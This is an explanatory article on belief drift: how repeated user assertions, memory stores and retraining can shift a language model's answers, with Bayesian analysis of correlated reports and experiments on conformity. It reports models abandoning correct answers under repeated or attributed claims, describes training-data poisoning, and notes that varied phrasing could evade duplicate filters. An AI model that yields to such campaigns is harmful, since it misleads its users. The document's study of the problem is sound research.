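# Resisting belief drift when many users repeat the same falsehood

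## What belief drift is and how many users can cause it

Belief drift occurs when an AI model's belief moves towards a claim by more than the evidence warrants. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Belief here means a model's stable tendency to answer and act as if a claim were true, and implies nothing about consciousness. One possible cause of drift is repetition, where many users tell an assistant the same falsehood and its answers start to shift towards it.

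An assistant whose training data ends in September 2024 might hear from thousands of users that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and from thousands of others that the United States has captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The first claim is false, since the capital is Canberra, and the second is true, since the capture happened in January 2026. Both contradict what the assistant learned in training, and both arrive as assertions, meaning statements made without further evidence. Within a single conversation they look much the same. An assistant that accepts both claims ends up telling people that Sydney is the capital, while one that rejects both denies that Maduro was captured.

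CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a real case of this denial. Within hours of the raid, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about the capture. A version of ChatGPT with the same September 2024 limit replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, said that any sensational claims the user was seeing probably came from misinformation. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT again and got the right answer because this time it searched the web.

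Presidents change often and capitals rarely do, so a model has some reason to accept the claim about the president more readily than the claim about the capital. But a user can remove most of that difference by adding, for example, that Australia moved its capital last month, which nothing in the training data rules out.

### Where a model's answers come from

Developers build a language model by having it predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random, and training adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, in small steps until the guesses improve. The model stores the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital only as a pattern in the weights, formed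 by all the text that pairs the two, and keeps no copy of the sentences themselves. A model's trained knowledge is what it answers from its weights alone, with no claim about the matter in its input. That knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has no training data.

Anything newer has to reach the model as text in its context window. The window contains all the text the model can refer to while it produces a reply: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, documents, search results, and the reply so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. On the company's larger models, it holds up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In-context updating is when a model revises its answer in response to something in the window, without any change to its weights.

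Many products also keep a memory store, which is text saved from earlier conversations and placed in the context window of later ones. ChatGPT's memory store began in 2024 as a list of notes, which the system mostly wrote when a user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the later method, in which a background process goes through many past chats, writes a summary of the user and updates it over time. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over.

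Finally, developers retrain models on what users write. Continual pre-training trains a finished model further on new text, still by predicting the next word. Preference tuning trains a model towards responses that people rated higher. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT is trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and even if they have opted out, giving a thumbs up or down may allow the whole conversation to be used for training. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default.

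### Three routes from many users to one model

A model in one chat has no access to what other users say in theirs. If ten thousand people separately type that Sydney is the capital of Australia, each conversation contains only one person's assertion, although the company's servers receive all ten thousand. The users' agreement can affect the model only if something carries it over from these separate conversations, which can happen in three ways.

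The most direct route is the context window, through a shared conversation or retrieved text. Shared conversations still play a small part. OpenAI began winding down ChatGPT's group chats in July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. A current example is Claude Tag, an assistant that works in the channels of the workplace chat service Slack. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, anyone in a channel can redirect a task by replying in its thread, even if someone else started the task. Retrieved text probably exposes the model to more people's claims, since one web search can return a page on which hundreds of people repeat the same thing. This route changes only the text the model is working from, and the change lasts as long as that text stays in the window. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first. Others condense the early part of a long conversation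 into a summary, which seems likely to keep a claim that several people repeated.

Memory is the second route. It changes what the model reads at the start of later conversations, and the change lasts until someone deletes the entry or the system rewrites it. Deleting the original chat may not be enough: OpenAI warns in its help pages that a saved memory can outlive the chat it came from. Most such stores belong to one person, though, so ten thousand believers in Sydney fill ten thousand separate stores, each with a single voice in it. Shared stores work differently. Two Claude Tag threads do not share state directly, but what the assistant learns in public channels goes into a memory that every channel in the workspace can use. A mistake that three colleagues settle on in one channel can then surface as background in another, where nobody ever asserted it. (Anyone in a channel can also correct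 or remove that channel's entries, so the same openness offers a repair.)

The third route, training, changes the model's weights, so its effects reach every user of the new model, including those who never raised the subject, and last as long as that model stays in service. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that the company may keep chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if a user allows it, and that changing this choice later does not remove the data from models already trained. Users can also contribute to training data without chatting with an assistant, since OpenAI lists public forums and posts among its training sources. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of continual pre-training, argues that false statements can pull the weights away from what the model learned before if they recur often enough, even if they don't dominate the data.

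Training is also slow. The Tow Center's researchers reasoned that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained its model in the two days between ChatGPT's wrong answer about Maduro and its right one. The correction came through the context window, so ChatGPT could have repeated its earlier denial in a new conversation without a web search.

The routes can also combine. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* notes that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has left the relevant setting on, so a claim can pass from a conversation into a memory and then into the weights.

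### Four ways to measure a model's belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the easy argument that models can tell you the capital of France, so they know it, and since knowledge is a kind of belief, they have beliefs. It then raises two doubts. A model might predict text reliably without representing the world the text describes. And even if it does represent the world, its representations are not necessarily beliefs, because a belief is distinguished by having truth as its standard of correctness. Researchers can study drift without settling this debate if they specify what they are measuring, and they have used four measures.

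The simplest measure of what a model believes is its stated answer to a direct question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes this approach, borrowing from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel the idea that a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text consistent with it, when asked directly.

A finer measure is the answer probability. Before a model outputs a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" even when the model always answers "Canberra". *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a test of this kind, asking a model whether an entity is real or fictional and measuring the probability of "real" as the next word.

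Belief drift can also show up in a model's actions. For example, someone could ask an assistant to book travel to a meeting in Australia's capital and check which city it books. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks like this, in which the model must choose between software tools and each choice implies a stance.

The last measure is the internal representation. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, and train a simple classifier called a probe to separate true statements from false ones. They then check whether the probe classifies "Sydney is the capital" as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal state should count as belief-like only if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity across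 subjects, and use, meaning that it helps produce the output.

These measures often disagree, and not always in the same direction. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had shifted 54.7% of its stated beliefs but only 40.6% of its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 went the other way, at 24.9% of stated beliefs and 40.0% of actions. Their explanation is that an action also depends on the demands of the task and on safety constraints, so it is never a pure readout of belief. (Moral dilemmas have no Canberra, so these figures show that words and deeds can come apart, and not how often a model gives up a plain fact.)

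A model's output can also differ from its internal representations. Sutradhar and Roger placed false claims in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model's answers agreed with a false claim, they nearly always cited the prompt as the source, and a tool for reading the model's activations detected terms like "false" and "wrong" well above their usual level.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* gives good reason not to use a probe to settle these disputes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality probe to Google's Gemma 3 model, then replayed scripted conversations to it, including one in which the assistant comes to describe itself as a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but on questions about the conversation's own topic it flipped and classified false answers as factual, even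 though the model's weights had not changed. A probe reading taken in the middle of a conversation about Australia's capital might therefore favour Sydney without indicating what the same model would answer in a fresh chat.

### Telling drift from things that resemble it

Suppose the assistant has just said "Sydney". That one reply could be drift, but there are at least four other things it could be.

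A "Sydney" answer might be chance, because models choose their words partly at random. OpenAI warns that the same question may get different answers. The test is to ask the question many times in fresh conversations, before and after the exposure, and compare how often the model answers "Sydney."

A model that states a falsehood might be role-playing. A user writing a comic novel, for example, may have asked for a character who is hopeless at geography. Ending the fiction and asking again tests for this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With only a system prompt, the model gave the character's identity every time it was asked. But prompting and light fine-tuning on in-character answers barely changed its internal truth readings, and the fine-tuned models maintained the character's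 outdated beliefs only 14.2% of the time when challenged. Training the character in more thoroughly raised that to 62.3% and modestly shifted the internal readings, so role-play trained into the weights can begin to look like belief.

Their result for prompting is in some tension with the flipping probes of Lampinen and colleagues, but the two teams used different models and different contexts, a character description in the first study and a developing conversation in the second. Lampinen and colleagues found a much weaker effect when the context was openly framed as a science-fiction story, which suggests that a model distinguishes a fiction from a conversation it is taking part in.

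The model might just be agreeing politely while otherwise still treating Canberra as the capital. Researchers call it factual sycophancy when a model adopts a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. One test is to tell the model to set aside what it was told and answer from first principles. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on Llama 3.3 70B. Models given a false fact in the prompt used it in practical tasks, even in estimates several steps removed, but often dropped it under scrutiny or in debate. Models trained on thousands of documents asserting the fact mostly stuck to it, unless it was absurd. One of these, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but still identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. So agreement and belief aren't sharply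 distinct. Challenging a model also puts pressure on it, and a model that sides with whoever spoke last will drop the claim whatever it believed before.

Attributing a claim to its source is sometimes appropriate. If a user mentions Maduro's capture to a model that cannot search, about the best reply it can give is "you tell me that this has happened, and it is later than my training data."

The change in the model's belief might also be justified updating. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants follow users' changing opinions over many sessions, separates revision caused by external evidence from drift caused by the model's own bias without new evidence. That is the right distinction, but it is hard to apply when the only input is what people say, because an assertion is itself a little evidence. A workable test is to hold the number of assertions fixed and vary their sources.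 If ten users have each read a different news report about Caracas, the model should move further than if all ten copied one post, and a model that moves equally far in both cases is responding only to the number of users.

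## How much agreement among users should count

One user's assertion is weak evidence, but the same assertion from a thousand users can be overwhelming evidence or hardly stronger than one user's, depending on how they came to believe it. We can use probability theory to work out how much their agreement should count.

### Adding up reports

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. To get the new odds, you multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a user's assertion, the likelihood ratio is

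P(user asserts the claim, if it is true) ÷ P(user asserts the claim, if it is false).

If 3 in every 100 users would bring up a claim when it is true, and 1 in every 100 would bring it up when it is false, the likelihood ratio of a user's assertion is 3. A ratio of 1 means the assertion is no evidence at all. Even a sincere user's assertion can have a ratio of 1, if they would have believed the claim whether or not it was true.

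Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are zero when a claim is as likely to be true as false and negative when it is probably false. On this scale

new log-odds = old log-odds + logarithm of the likelihood ratio,

so independent reports simply add up.

In an example with invented numbers, a claim starts with a probability of one in a million, or log-odds of about -13.8. Each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which adds about 1.1 to the log-odds. Twelve reports raise the probability to about 35%, a thirteenth raises it to 61%, and twenty raise it above 99.9%. A claim that starts at one in a thousand, as the fall of a president might, passes even odds after only seven reports.

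That ought to worry anyone who runs an assistant with millions of users, because for almost any claim, thirteen of them will make it. Bayes' rule holds for any evidence, as long as the likelihood ratio for each new report takes account of everything the model already has. The example broke that condition by giving the thirteenth report the same ratio of 3 as the first, as if the earlier reports, the silent users and the model's own training made no difference to it.

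### Ten messages from one user

The easiest case is one user making the same claim ten times. Someone who has made a claim nine times will probably make it a tenth time whether or not it is true, so the tenth message has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the claim's probability started at one in a million, it should be roughly three in a million after ten messages, about the same as after one. Counting the messages as ten independent reports would wrongly raise it to about 1 in 18.

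When a user repeats a claim, the later messages may carry a little information. Suppose the assistant has replied that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If 90% of users who are right would persist after that reply, and 60% of those who are wrong would, then persisting has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the user's claim. Each further repetition is weaker evidence, because the people still arguing after several rounds are increasingly those who would argue whether or not they were right. If the user checks the Australian parliament's website and comes back, that is new evidence, but it comes from the website rather than the repetition.

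### A thousand users with one source

Now suppose that 1,000 users make the claim once each. If they were independent, they would multiply its odds by a number with 478 digits. Real users are rarely independent. Many will have read the same post, or heard the claim from someone who had. Source dependence is the degree to which reports share an origin or an error in this way, so that later ones add less than the first. The usual correction replaces the number of reports, k, with an effective number of sources:

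k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between any two users' errors. If r is 0, then k reports are worth k. If r is 1, they are worth one, which is the case of the user who repeats themselves.

The formula is easiest to understand when each user estimates a number, such as a city's population. Part of each user's error comes from the common source, and the rest is their own, such as from misremembering. The correlation r is the common part's share of the total variance. Averaging over many users shrinks their individual errors towards zero but leaves the common error unchanged, so the effective number of sources can never exceed 1/r. When r is 0.2, the limit is five. A thousand users count as 4.98 sources, and a million count as only slightly more.

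In the running example, five reports multiply the odds by about 240 and leave the claim near 1 in 4,000. Other correlations give very different results:

| Correlation between users' errors | What 1,000 users are worth | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | practically certain |
| 0.05 | 19.6 | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | about 1 in 20 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | about 1 in 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | about 1 in 110,000 |

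If the correlation among users is above about 0.08, no number of them can make this claim more likely true than false. The number of users therefore matters much less than the correlation, which the assistant will seldom know.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula behind the table is exact when errors follow a normal distribution, with the same variance for every report and the same correlation between every pair. In other cases it is only an approximation, and it can be a poor one. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out the exact answer for yes/no questions where several reports are noisy copies of one source and each report is right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they were worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

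Those gaps are small, but they widen as the number of copies grows. Once enough copies agree, it's clear what the source said, and the only remaining doubt is whether the source was right. If the 1,000 users in the example are noisy copies of one yes/no source, each right three times in four, their agreement multiplies the odds by less than 9 instead of 240, and the claim's probability stays near 1 in 117,000.

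When some users depend on each other more than others do, the formula can instead give too few sources. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 users copied one post and the other 100 each found out for themselves. That makes 101 sources, but the average correlation across all pairs is 0.81, so the formula gives 1.2.

You need questions with known answers to estimate r, because you have to check whether people tend to be wrong together. Agreement alone isn't a sign of dependence, since people who are usually right will usually agree. As Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence*, two people who are each right five times in six will reach the same conclusion at least two-thirds of the time.

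Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much agreement is worth as evidence among LLM judges, language models that decide which of two responses is better. Developers often have several judges vote and treat agreement as a sign of quality. The team made ten judges by giving five small open models two styles of prompt each, then compared their verdicts with trusted labels on 1,133 pairs of responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. That figure describes how much the average error rate varies. The team warns that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, or mean that you could discard all but three or four judges.

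Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had even more correlated errors. Each was right on 91–93% of a set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority was still right 93% of the time, the highest rate of any group tested on those pairs. Reports can be both reliable and highly dependent, and then the first is useful but the others add little.

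Ignoring the dependence also changed conclusions. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found one set of responses significantly better, while a test that treated each pair of responses as one observation did not. (An average correlation can mislead here too. When errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable.)

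These judges never saw each other's answers, but models from different companies learn from much the same text. Human users who have never met may likewise have used the same textbook or search engine, though the figure of 0.21 doesn't apply to them.

Bara tested what happens when many reports rest on the same evidence. A small language model read a short memo about a fictional company and estimated its revenue by combining three figures. Bara then pooled between 1 and 32 of these estimates with a formula that treated them as independent, and checked how often the true revenue fell inside a range that should contain it 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the formula had narrowed the range as if each estimate came from a separate memo. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the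 problem disappeared, and the formula did as well as one that accounted for which estimates shared a memo.

The model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors. With a formula that accounted for the shared memo but not for these correlated errors, coverage still fell to 85%. Accounting for both restored it to between 94% and 95%. Users who consult the same chatbot about the same article could likewise share both a source and a misreading of it.

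Bara proves that the assistant can't, in general, tell from the messages themselves how many sources lie behind them. Suppose that two reports agree, that each is right 70% of the time, and that the claim started at even odds. The claim now has a probability of 0.70 if one report is a copy of the other, and 0.845 if they are independent. The words are identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the words can give the right probability in both.

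Similar wording is sometimes a sign of copying, but it can be very misleading. Bara tried a common method that groups reports with similar wording and counts each group once. Rewording the explanations attached to four reports changed the inferred number of groups by 1.4 on average, while raising the true number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04. The test was deliberately artificial and used template text, but it shows why an assistant needs provenance, a record of where each report came from. It also shows how easily a campaign that varies its phrasing could get past a filter for duplicates. Whether language models discount copies when they have a record of provenance is a separate question that requires experiments.

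### The users who said nothing

Even perfectly independent reports can mislead the assistant if it ignores the users who didn't mention the claim. Suppose 1,000 users have talked to the assistant about Australian politics, and 13 of them mentioned the claim. As before, 3% would mention it if it were true and 1% if it were false, so the assistant should expect about 30 mentions if the claim is true and about 10 if it is false.

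Each of the thirteen reports still adds 1.1 to the log-odds. But silence is slightly more probable if the claim is false, so each of the 987 silent users subtracts about 0.02, for a total of 20.1. The net change is -5.9. The same thirteen reports that carried the claim past even odds now leave its odds about 350 times lower than at the start. It would take 31 reports to reach even odds.

How much users' agreement supports a claim depends on how many people repeat it compared with how many would if it were true. If Australia had moved its capital to Sydney, an assistant with millions of users would hear about it from a great many Australians within days, so hearing from only a few hundred people would be evidence against the move.

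Users are also more likely to state a belief when the assistant contradicts it. Someone who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra has no reason to say so to an assistant that already gives that answer, while someone who thinks it is Sydney may well object. Most users who comment on an answer therefore disagree with it, so when the answer is correct, most of these users are wrong.

Common misconceptions weaken each report further. People often assume that a country's largest city is its capital, so many users would wrongly name Sydney as Australia's. If 3% of users would assert the claim when it is true and 2.5% when it is false, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and it takes 76 independent reports instead of 13 to pass even odds. For a very popular mistake, the ratio approaches 1 and the number of reports hardly matters. The ratio can even fall below 1 if people repeat a myth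 more readily than they would a dull fact.

### Claims the model has already read

The starting probability of one in a million reflects what the model learned in training, from text that includes many people calling Sydney the capital and many more reliable sources naming Canberra. If a user picked up the mistake from an old forum thread, that thread may already have affected the model's weights, in which case treating the user's claim as new evidence would count the thread twice.

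Bara makes a related point about models that summarise reports. A model told only to paraphrase a document may correct or supplement it from what it learned in training, so its weights are an additional, unlisted source. Bara used fictional companies in the experiment for this reason. Under Bara's definition, a report adds nothing if it carries no information about the question beyond what the recipient already has. An assistant already has the information in its weights, so a user's assertion should change its beliefs only to the extent that the assertion adds to that information.

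How much users' agreement adds to what a model learned in training depends on the claim. Most people's beliefs about capitals, the boiling point of water or the date of a famous battle come from the same kinds of books and websites that models learn from, so a thousand users who agree may add close to nothing. There is no such overlap for events after the knowledge cutoff. If a model's training data ends in September 2024, no user's belief that the United States captured Maduro in January 2026 can come from that data. The users may still depend on each other if they all saw the same news agency's report. There is also little overlap on private or local matters, such as a user's own job, where users usually know best.

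This argument assumes that the model learned properly from its training data, which isn't always so. An obscure fact may have appeared there only twice and barely changed the weights. A user who repeats that fact then supplies evidence that the model was trained on but didn't retain, so the evidence should be discounted only slightly for overlapping with the training data.

### "So many people cannot be wrong"

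The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is a mathematical result related to this saying. It assumes that an odd number of people vote on a yes/no question, that each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and that they err independently. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

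Applied to an assistant's users, the everyday argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Many different people assert the claim.
2. Each is more likely to be right than wrong about it.
3. They make their mistakes independently.
4. They are a majority of the people who have a view.

From these it concludes that the claim is almost certainly true.

It is hard for an assistant to tell whether many different people are speaking, because it sees accounts and one person can open many. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and Bara borrowed the name for reports that grow in number without adding evidence.

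The premise that each person is probably right fails for common misconceptions. Under the jury theorem, adding voters then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Voters need not all be equally good, but on average they must be right more often than wrong. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *What to Believe Now* raises this point against the philosopher David Coady, who uses jury theorems to defend democracy. The reviewer notes that checking whether voters meet the condition seems to require an independent way of finding the right answer. An assistant has the same problem when it relies on its users for a fact it can't look up.

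Users who share a source are not independent. Bara recounts a 2004 result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who modelled jurors whose votes all derive from one body of evidence. In their model, a larger jury no longer guarantees the right verdict, because the evidence can mislead even the most competent jurors. Adding jurors only makes it more certain that the jury has read the evidence correctly.

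A thousand objections to an assistant's current answer may come from a small minority of users, because those who agree with the answer aren't counted. In an actual vote among independent and equally reliable people, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin, so a result of 510 to 500 is exactly as strong as 10 to 0.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also depends on how probable the claim was before the vote. Among the 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, a typical vote would be 61 to 40. That margin multiplies the odds of a claim by about 5,000, which raises a one-in-a-million claim to only about 1 in 200. A majority that is right on 98% of ordinary questions can therefore easily be wrong about a very improbable claim.

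### Whether followers count

Philosophers have argued about the narrower question of whether someone who simply follows another person's opinion adds any support to it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who must choose between two experts and wonders whether to side with the one who has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a second or third follower gives the novice no further reason to agree with the guru.

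The proof uses likelihood ratios. Call the guru X, the follower Y and the claim H. The ratio for hearing from both is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so this factor is 1 and drops out. Someone who adopts only 80% or 40% of X's opinions also adds nothing, as long as the proportion is the same for true opinions as for false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, Y must be more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. That could happen because Y investigated separately or tested X's reasons against possible objections.

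A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. In Goldman's example, even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, their greater numbers would not justify a novice in believing them.

Coady (2006) rejects the general principle in *When experts disagree*, arguing that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. As Alves and Posselt reconstruct the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, although a novice's estimate of the expert can change. People who follow a weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If a novice isn't sure how reliable the forecaster is, learning that sensible people follow the forecaster gives the novice a reason to trust the forecaster more, and so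 to be more confident in the forecast.

Coady also disputes Goldman's other example, rumour. Goldman holds that hearing a rumour from more people gives you no more reason to believe it if all of them accepted it uncritically. In *Rumour Has It*, Coady (2006) defends rumours as an important source of justified belief. Coady argues in a later book that people often know something about the subjects they gossip about, and that they hold back implausible stories to protect their credibility. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants that these habits help, but objects that an interesting and plausible story can also spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. How much weight a rumour deserves then depends on what you know about why people are passing it on.

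Adam Elga had called it "completely uncontroversial" that an outside opinion should count only so far as it is independent of opinions already considered. Jennifer Lackey denied this in 2013. Barnett sets out her reply using an exam on which Chad copies Beth's answer, and asks whether Chad's agreement should impress a third student. Chad may have checked Beth's working before copying it, or at least made sure that Beth is good at logic. Either way, Chad has exercised some judgement, which Lackey calls autonomous dependence, and the agreement deserves some weight. If Chad copied without thinking, the agreement is worthless, but Lackey attributes that to Chad's irrationality. Chad would then not be Beth's intellectual equal, and the disputed principle concerns equals.

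Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn sexes chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people do it by how they strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, the right response is to be undecided. The millions count as one opinion, because anyone who knew the set-up could have predicted that they would all agree with one another. Barnett proposes as a general test that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you had already counted.

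That test allows for much of what Lackey and Coady wanted. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six and that Chad catches half of her mistakes. Chad's agreement wasn't certain in advance, and it raises the probability that their answer is right from 83% to 91%. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would have raised it to 96%. Chad's agreement also counts as evidence under Goldman's condition, because he is more likely to agree when Beth is right.

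Coady's forecasters also fit if the calculation includes the novice's uncertainty. If a website is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time), a claim's appearance there has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If one follower, who believes 80% of what a good website publishes and 40% of what a worthless one does, also believes the claim, the ratio rises to 3.3. More followers who each judge the site for themselves raise it further, but never above 9, the ratio for a website known to be good. So Coady is right that followers can count as evidence, and Goldman is right that the evidence they add is limited. A thousand users who all trust that website can raise a claim's probability from one in a million to at most nine in a million.

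Independence doesn't always make agreement more reliable. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) examines Finnur Dellsén's attempted proof that a consensus is more reliable when experts reach it independently. The proof assumes that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a truth. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, all their extra agreement must then be on falsehoods. If you assume instead that both groups are equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the result reverses. Dependence can also help, as when two experts combine what they know to rule out an alternative that neither could rule out alone. Ten users who argued a question through in a forum might deserve more credit than ten who each made a quick guess.

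An assistant usually knows nothing about how its users came to agree, so it also needs a default assumption. Goldman reports a suggestion by John Pollock that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat experts as independent and count them. That may be reasonable for a panel of scientists, but with chat users there is generally some evidence against independence, since hundreds of people seldom bring up the same new claim in the same week by coincidence. The common prompt could be a real event or one viral post about an event that never happened.

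## Whether repetition alone changes a model's answer

Repetition means the same claim appears again with no new evidence. If a user types that the capital of Australia is Sydney six times, the last five messages should hardly change an assistant's answer. Under majority pressure, six people make the claim once each, and their agreement may carry some information. Many experiments on models have mixed the two, since a prompt in which six people give the same wrong answer also contains that answer six times.

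### The illusory truth effect in people

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had people rate 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session, whether they were true or false.

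In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small null-result studies that seemed to be missing from the literature, they estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, a small but robust effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) found the effect immediately after the first exposure and also a day, a week and a month later. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth kept rising with repetition, but each repetition added less than the last.

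The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is that people find familiar statements easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. They proposed that people consult their knowledge only when ease of processing hasn't already settled the matter. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two experiments, with 324 people, whose results favored the reverse order, in which people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease only when knowledge fails. Ye and colleagues also note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. The effect is well established for claims people are unsure of, but psychologists still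 dispute how far it extends to claims people know to be false.

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 1,000 people and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would rate a statement as more true if they had seen it before. GPT-3 had no memory between prompts, so the researchers copied its first round of ratings into the prompt for the second. The statements were mostly obscure, such as that the Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches. If GPT-3 had earlier rated a statement for something other than truth, such as interest, its later truth rating rose by about 0.54 points on a six-point scale, for a statement that started in the middle of the scale. The people's ratings rose by 0.26. Neither GPT-3 nor the people rated repeated statements as more interesting, important or cheerful. The effect on truth ratings disappeared in both when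 the first rating had also been about truth.

### Taking the speaker away

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the effect of repeating an answer from the effect of attributing it to people. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. The questions, nearly all multiple-choice, came from seven datasets covering science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and logical reasoning.

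In each trial, the researchers read the model's answer twice. On the first read, they record the probability the model gives to each option. They then show it its own answer, insert a short block of text and ask the question again. In the main condition, the block contains six lines that all assert whichever wrong option had the highest probability on the first read. The researchers always take the model's most probable answer, so any change must come from the added text, not from randomness. Their main measure is harmful revision, the share of initially right answers that are wrong on the second read.

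| Text inserted between the two reads | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong option, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same option from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same option from named people in conversation | 66.8% |
| The same option from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

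Hu and Qu call the 66.5% of right answers that changed when no speaker was named a speaker-free floor. Naming an expert panel added just 12.9 percentage points, bringing the total to nearly 80%. If the experiment had included only the expert panel, readers might have credited the experts with the whole effect. The lines changed fewer right answers when they were attributed to numbered people than when they were unattributed.

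The result held up in several variations. The rate of harmful revision was 65.9% when each line was reworded and 60.7% when the lines asserted a random wrong option instead of the most tempting one. Even when a model had given its right answer a probability above 99%, the lines changed it in 52–70% of cases. When two of the models answered in their own words without seeing the options, harmful revision was 75.4%. But a plain request to double-check already changed about 49% of right answers in this format, so the assertion added only 26.5 points, about half of what it added in multiple choice.

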